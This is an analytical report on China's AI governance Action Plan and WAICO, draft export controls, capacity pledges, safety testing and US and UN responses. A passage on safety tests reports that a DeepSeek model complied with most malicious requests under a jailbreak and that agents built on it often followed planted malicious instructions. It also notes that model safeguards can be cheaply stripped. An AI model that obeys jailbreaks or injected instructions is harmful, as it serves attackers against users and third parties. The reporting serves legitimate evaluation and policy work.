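Two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, have apparently been through the process. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account belonging to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that both had registered and completed their open releases and overseas licensing. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes an English version in which the companies "obtained" rights, and the headline presents this as clearance. The Chinese wording describes a completed registration and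 doesn't mention approval. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, and Stan's outlet had not verified the post. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) points out that DeepSeek could already operate abroad, since foreigners were using its models before this.

The episode suggests how officials read the interim rule. The rule does not list open release among the events that require registration, but an open licence permits use abroad, and DeepSeek and MiniMax seem to have registered for that reason.

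Public comments closed on 15 November. It is unclear whether the ministries have since issued final rules, so this report treats the October text as a draft. Yuyuan Tantian reported that officials had already adjusted the AI entries over several months in response to companies, so the thresholds could change again.

The Action Plan limited sharing to "non-sensitive technology resources" without defining them. The draft proposes a list of what China considers sensitive, which is narrower than the July talks might have suggested. The draft is harder to reconcile with the plan's promise of equal access, because the Commerce Ministry also promised "more convenience and support" for certain exports among WAICO members. A country's membership would therefore affect its access to restricted technology, although Yuyuan Tantian contrasted China's approach with American rules that vary by country.

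### Capacity building

Points 4 and 12 of the Action Plan offered developing countries infrastructure, training, joint laboratories and shared datasets. The main pledges since then are roughly 5,000 training places and several regional cooperation centres. The NDRC and other departments added a plan for international AI cooperation on 17 July 2026. It covers eight areas, including data, computing power, open source, applications and digital talent, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The article gives no budget, deadline or number of countries for any of them.

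Five thousand trainees, spread evenly over the 134 members of the Group of 77, comes to about 37 per country, which might staff a small regulator but would not train a workforce. The figure also does not show how long the courses last, and a week's seminar is very different from a master's degree. Proof of delivery would be a count of people who had finished, with their countries and courses. The count should exclude anyone who would have come anyway, because China was training foreign officials under bilateral programmes long before 2025. The cooperation centres need the same check, since renaming an existing joint laboratory adds no capacity.

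Alongside the plan, the NDRC published ten case studies of Chinese cooperation abroad, covering more countries and regions than earlier editions. The case studies do not show how much the Action Plan has achieved. The collection was the third in three years, so the series began before the Action Plan existed, and an agency choosing its own ten best projects is unlikely to include failures.

Malaysia is a better-documented case. In the Fudan University report *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, Yao (2026) describes how the Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud runs its infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models. Malaysia's national platform for supplying AI models and a national training laboratory have adapted models from Z.ai. These real, locally operated projects show that Chinese technology can support a country's own AI plans. But a Malaysian company could buy the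 chips and download the models without the Action Plan, so it is hard to call the result aid.

Yao argues that cooperation should go beyond buying equipment, access to platforms and short courses, and should leave countries with their own computing infrastructure, skilled people, models for neglected languages and tools for testing safety. The number of training places is among the least informative figures China could publish for judging whether it meets this demanding standard.

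Cheung and Wang give China more credit for what it has already delivered. They compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded to lend to developing countries. They argue that a bank has to arrange each loan, whereas China has already handed over the models. That is true of the weights, but computing power is harder to give away, and China is short of it, so it has little to spare for others. Liang said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, with production capacity a further constraint.

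The offer may also come with unwritten conditions. Zhang Huibin, a law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt Chinese open models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" attached to them. This is one scholar's hope, not a statement of policy. Open weights also weaken the effect, because a country can modify a downloaded model and ignore its maker.

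### Safety rules and safety tests

On safety, point 10 called for risk assessment, tiered management, testing and emergency response. China's main domestic document on these subjects is the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 and revised in September 2025, seven weeks after the Action Plan. The second version added a principle on preventing loss of control and proposed grading risk by where a system operates, how capable it is and how widely people use it. This is more practical than anything in the Action Plan, but the framework is guidance and sets no penalty for developers who ignore it.

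Chinese leaders have also returned to human control, which the Action Plan leaves out. In July 2026 Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, and of monitoring and emergency response. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson gave the same aim as a reason for the export controls in October. The one concrete step on emergencies came in September, when China and the United States set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Each government can share only what it knows, so the channel's usefulness will depend on how quickly companies report incidents to their own governments.

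China has fewer binding rules on extreme risks. It has regulated public generative AI services since 2023, and some providers must pass a security assessment, but those rules deal largely with content and data. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving how it monitors and assesses AI risks but sets no thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Cheung and Wang found that tiered control of open models had not made it into legislation by August 2026. One scholar they cite, Huang Li, wants to bar the publication of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

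The October draft is the nearest thing to a binding rule, and part of it directly addresses danger. The ministries would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. However, an export ban doesn't stop a company from building such a system in China. The three general conditions for large models measure size and rank, so a model can meet all of them without being tested for the harm it could do. The interim registration mainly collects the names of the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. This information is useful for controlling trade, but a safety regulator would also want test results.

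In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. CAISI was not disinterested, since it had been assigned to evaluate Chinese models under America's AI Action Plan, but bias alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

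DeepSeek's own assessment, in a *Nature* paper on R1 the same month, was milder. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with an external risk-control system added. That system protects users of DeepSeek's service but doesn't come with the downloadable weights, so the lower rating is the relevant one for open release.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, came closest to the testing that point 10 describes. In July 2025 it published tests of Chinese and foreign models in seven areas of risk. The tests used a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable danger. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line on persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that models had also crossed it on biological and chemical risks.

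All three sets of results are more than a year old, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 have appeared since. A moderate rating for R1 is a poor guide to whether either newer model could help someone build a weapon. Because the weights are public, foreign laboratories can test this without asking permission. Yuyuan Tantian similarly argued, in defending the export draft, that testing a model costs far less than training one and that open weights let many more people do the testing.

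## Responses from governments and analysts

Most early coverage compared the Action Plan with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released three days earlier. The comparison is a little unfair to both, because it sets America's competitive side against China's diplomatic one. The American plan gives instructions to federal agencies and names a lead department for most tasks, while the Chinese plan is an appeal to other countries. Mok (2025) pointed out in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* that China sets out its own strategy for winning the competition in other planning documents.

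| | America's AI Action Plan | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "Unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" | Shared development, with AI as an international public good |
| Open models | Support for American open models as possible global standards; developers decide what to release | Open-source communities and shared documentation, for "non-sensitive" resources |
| Technology abroad | Exports of chips, models and software to countries that join an American "AI alliance"; tighter chip controls | Infrastructure, training and joint laboratories for developing countries |
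| International bodies | American influence in existing bodies, to promote innovation and counter China | The UN as the "main channel" |
| Safety | Government tests for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks; research on interpretability and control | Risk assessment, tiered rules and testing, without thresholds or named capabilities |

The US and Chinese governments are closer on openness than their language suggests. The White House favors open models because start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, firms can keep sensitive data in-house, and academics can examine the weights. A Chinese official could give the same reasons. Both governments also limit what they share, since the United States withholds advanced chips and China has left itself room to withhold anything "sensitive".

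On safety, America's AI Action Plan is more concrete than China's. In it, the White House admitted that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and asked the Pentagon's research agency to start a programme on the problem. The White House also wanted federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. But it treated most of this as national security work for American agencies, and the plan includes nothing like China's proposal that countries recognise one another's safety tests.

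Liang counted 20 uses of "global" and 16 of "international" in the Action Plan, and contrasted them with American complaints about adversaries "free-riding on our innovation". Word counts are a poor test, since anyone writing for a world audience will often use "global". Still, the difference in tone probably helped China. Iria Puyosa, one of six experts in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, thought developing countries might hesitate to depend more on a power that seemed unwilling to consider their needs.

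### Washington's position since 2025

The US government has consistently opposed global AI governance. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science office, told the UN that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). He also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he again rejected global governance of AI and complained of "a general atmosphere of fear" at the UN's Global Dialogue (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

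In the New Delhi speech, Kratsios also offered developing countries new financing from American development agencies, help for their own technology companies, and a Tech Prosperity Corps of volunteers to help put AI into public services. The offer addresses much the same needs as point 12 of the Action Plan, but through bilateral deals built around American exports.

The US administration objects to bodies with authority over AI but will still use forums and bilateral arrangements that suit it. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but described continuing talks about coordinating on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). Three months later Washington agreed to its incident channel with Beijing.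 The administration has also backed a second term for the American head of the International Telecommunication Union, as Mok noted.

*China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that industry executives told Politico they were unnerved by a US order forcing Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models. They said the order, which the administration later reversed, could make the American export programme harder to sell abroad.

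#### The House chairmen's report

A bill that advanced in the US Congress in September 2026 would publicise the risks of Chinese open models and promote American alternatives, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation, which they announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

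In the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report, the chairmen base their argument on the history of Huawei. American carriers bought Huawei's network equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also accuse Chinese developers of harvesting the outputs of American models to copy their abilities. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

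The findings on adoption are the best supported. The committees obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concede that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price buyers want. Evidence from three companies cannot establish how common Chinese models are across the economy, and the chairmen admit that much of the use is hard to track.

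To support their claim that Beijing deliberately seeks dependence, the chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The phrase is damaging, but it reflects how some researchers think and does not establish why Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes model weights. Both companies have ordinary commercial reasons to do so.

The security argument is serious but only partly about China. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools at about the level of Mythos Preview, which its American developer had held back from general release five months earlier. Anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing. The same would be true of an equally capable American open model, and the chairmen want the United States to build one.

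### The UN and other governments

At WAIC on 17 July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO the "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and described China's open-source strategy as "an enormous global success" (Guterres (2026), in *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*). He also insisted on respect for human rights and international law, and on human control over life-and-death decisions.

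Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a story about WAICO, quotes selectively from Guterres's speech. It includes his line that "every nation needs a seat at the table" but omits his next sentence, which said that the table "has now been built through the Global Dialogue", the UN's own forum. It also omits his remarks on human rights.

In the same speech, Guterres also requested support for a UN network on capacity building and a UN fund for AI, and China is an obvious backer for both. His tone had been much darker in Geneva earlier that month, when he described AI as an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent" (Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). His praise in Shanghai was probably sincere, but he was also speaking as a guest who needed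 China's help.

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, called the creation of WAICO "a decision of historic significance" and offered to host its first meeting and a regional office, according to his press service (Akorda's *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026)). He also praised Xi as "a great leader of historic scale". The day before, Kazakhstan and China had announced more than 70 commercial documents worth over $15 billion, though some were only memoranda (The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body’s First Meeting* (2026)). His compliments are therefore weaker evidence of what Kazakhstan thinks about AI governance than his specific requests, which included common standards for testing and certifying AI systems and safeguards against cyberattacks and fraud.

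In Southeast Asia, Indonesia endorsed WAICO quickly, although it usually avoids taking sides between Washington and Beijing. The prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand both spoke at the opening ceremony. Cambodia signed, but public accounts do not list Thailand among the founders. The clearest evidence of African governments' views is that ten of them were original signatories. India and the EU's member states have not joined, but this is weak evidence of their views, since a government may stay out because it objects to China's norms or because it sees little to gain.

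### Is there a real gap in access?

Chinese scholars defend the Action Plan mainly as an answer to unequal access to AI. Liang calls development "the ultimate goal" of AI governance, and Liu (2025), in *A new paradigm*, sees the plan as a shift from putting technology first to putting development first. Both wrote for state media and judged the plan generously. For example, Liu placed capacity building "at the top of the agenda", although it is the twelfth of the plan's thirteen points.

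China's basic claim that developing countries are falling behind has support from outside China, however. Guterres noted that a third of humanity is still offline. Kratsios, who had good reason to reject a Chinese argument, told an audience in New Delhi that developing countries were falling behind and lacked both finance and technical skill.

The UN process on AI governance drew more than 1,500 submissions. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments put capacity building first, while most non-government groups put safety first. The respondents chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample, but the ranking is more reliable evidence of what governments want than the speeches in Shanghai, where they were China's guests. It shows that capacity building, which China chose to emphasize, is popular with governments, but it does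 not measure support for China's approach to it.

The best reply to Liang and Liu is that the Action Plan identifies needs but came without a budget to meet them. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, makes a similar point in the institute's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). On the evidence so far, she considers WAICO mostly a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. The vague announcement also fits a pattern in Chinese diplomacy. Xi's 5,000 training places, for instance, are spread over five years.

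A permanent secretariat could still let small countries compare what each has obtained from China and bargain together, which they cannot easily do in separate bilateral deals. Blablová herself expects WAICO to give China a standing group of supporters at the UN. Her reading will look weaker if WAICO starts a jointly funded programme that no bilateral agreement already covers.

### Dependence on Chinese technology

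In *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, Cronin and Lai of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, accept that China's offer has substance and consider it dangerous for that reason. They argue that a country that takes Chinese chips, cloud services, models, standards and training together will find it hard to switch to other suppliers, which would give China political leverage over that country's government. They cite Indonesia, where Huawei dominates the 5G networks and Chinese firms have invested heavily in online shopping.

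The argument is strong for hardware and weaker for models. A country that has built its data centres around Huawei's chips would have to pay a lot to switch, and it needs Huawei for repairs and upgrades. But a country can keep an open model it has downloaded, or replace it with another. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, points out in the same CEIAS collection that open weights deprive developers of pricing power, because nobody can charge a lasting premium for a model anyone can run.

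Access to newer versions of Chinese models could be restricted. The House chairmen note that some recent Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and China's draft export controls would give officials a say over future releases. Users could keep the old model but fall behind if they can't get newer ones.

Cronin and Lai propose an American programme that would offer friendly countries everything from chips to regulatory advice, with the stated aim of avoiding dependence. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council read America's AI Action Plan as an attempt to create dependence on American products. A developing country could reasonably worry about relying on either the United States or China, and the safest response may be to buy from both.

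### State-centred norms and the meaning of a signature

Another objection is that China's rules might spread with its technology. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Basu (2026) argues that Beijing sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control and wants international norms to reflect that. In this view, Chinese projects abroad expand China's power, and its UN diplomacy makes its approach respectable. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, argues in the CEIAS collection that an institution gradually changes what governments regard as normal practice by training officials, setting standards and bringing governments together, even if it never issues a controversial rule.

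Basu, a consultant to the UN Development Programme, and Caster, a campaigner, both have professional commitments to human rights. These may lead them to expect the worst from Beijing, but they also lead them to examine issues that governments focused on trade tend to overlook. Puyosa noted that African and Latin American digital rights groups share some of their concerns, particularly about surveillance.

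The best reply to Basu comes partly from Basu's own evidence. Internet shutdowns and content blocking have spread to democracies such as India and Indonesia, mainly for domestic reasons, so governments that want more control do not need to learn it from China. Sovereignty is not a uniquely Chinese idea either, since Kratsios also urged his audience in New Delhi to pursue "sovereign policies". The American version leaves more room for companies, but neither version offers citizens much protection from their own governments.

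On 21 May 2026, Basu wrote that developing countries had not "backed the new institutional architecture proposed by Beijing". Eight weeks later, the first 29 of WAICO's 38 founders, most of them developing countries, signed its agreement. Basu's claim was already too strong in May, because Tokayev had publicly supported the proposed organisation in August 2025, according to Xinhua's *Kazakh President Voices Support for China's Global AI Cooperation Initiative* (2025).

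Basu's broader judgement that China had not won "wholesale buy-in" has held up better. The 38 founders include Russia and Belarus, which are not in the Group of 77, so at most 36 of the group's 134 members (27%) are founders.

Signing the agreement shows that a government wants to join the organisation and does not mind being seen as a member. It is little evidence of the government's views on norms, because the agreement requires members to accept very little, according to its public summaries. Kazakhstan, for example, appears to be keeping its options open. It joined Pax Silica, an American-backed framework for chip and mineral supply chains, three weeks before it signed. The Times of Central Asia, citing a Reuters source, reports that Kazakhstan was also the only founder named in Washington's AI Opportunity Statement.

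Votes would be better evidence, especially on a UN text that divided states over human rights or the role of civil society. China's 2024 resolution does not help here because it passed without a vote. Changes in members' own AI laws would be stronger evidence still. If Caster is right about training and standards, those changes would take years to appear, so their absence today does not prove him wrong.

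### Whether to engage

The journal *Nature* argued in a 2025 editorial that other countries should engage with China's lead on AI governance. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society made the case in more detail after attending WAIC in 2026. Graylin agrees with critics that China means to compete with Western-led institutions, but thinks that what WAICO offers closely matches the UN's planned fund, and that a boycott would leave the subject to China just as the UN has made it a priority. Graylin suggests smaller steps, such as observer status and technical work on standards for safety testing.

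Sceptics answer that these openings require little of Beijing and make Chinese standards look multilateral. They can also point to the findings of Graylin and colleagues in Shanghai, where Graylin's contacts described safety in Chinese regulation mainly as control of information, and the leading laboratories treated it as compliance. Paul Triolo, a co-author, was more hopeful and saw a serious network of testing institutes taking shape. But he found little public evidence that its strongest member, Shanghai AI Laboratory, could demand access to a company's model before release.

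Several of Graylin's contacts argued that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe by leaving less computing power for tests. This argument is self-serving for companies that want more chips, but it may be true, since testing does use computing power. The companies could support it by publishing how much computing power they now use for tests.

Two Western speakers at earlier conferences, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, were absent in 2026, according to *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026). Graylin responds to sceptics that an arrangement is worth having if it improves on the present and gives outsiders something new to check. A government could try this with little commitment by seeking observer status and asking to see the test results behind any safety certificate that WAICO's members agree to recognise.
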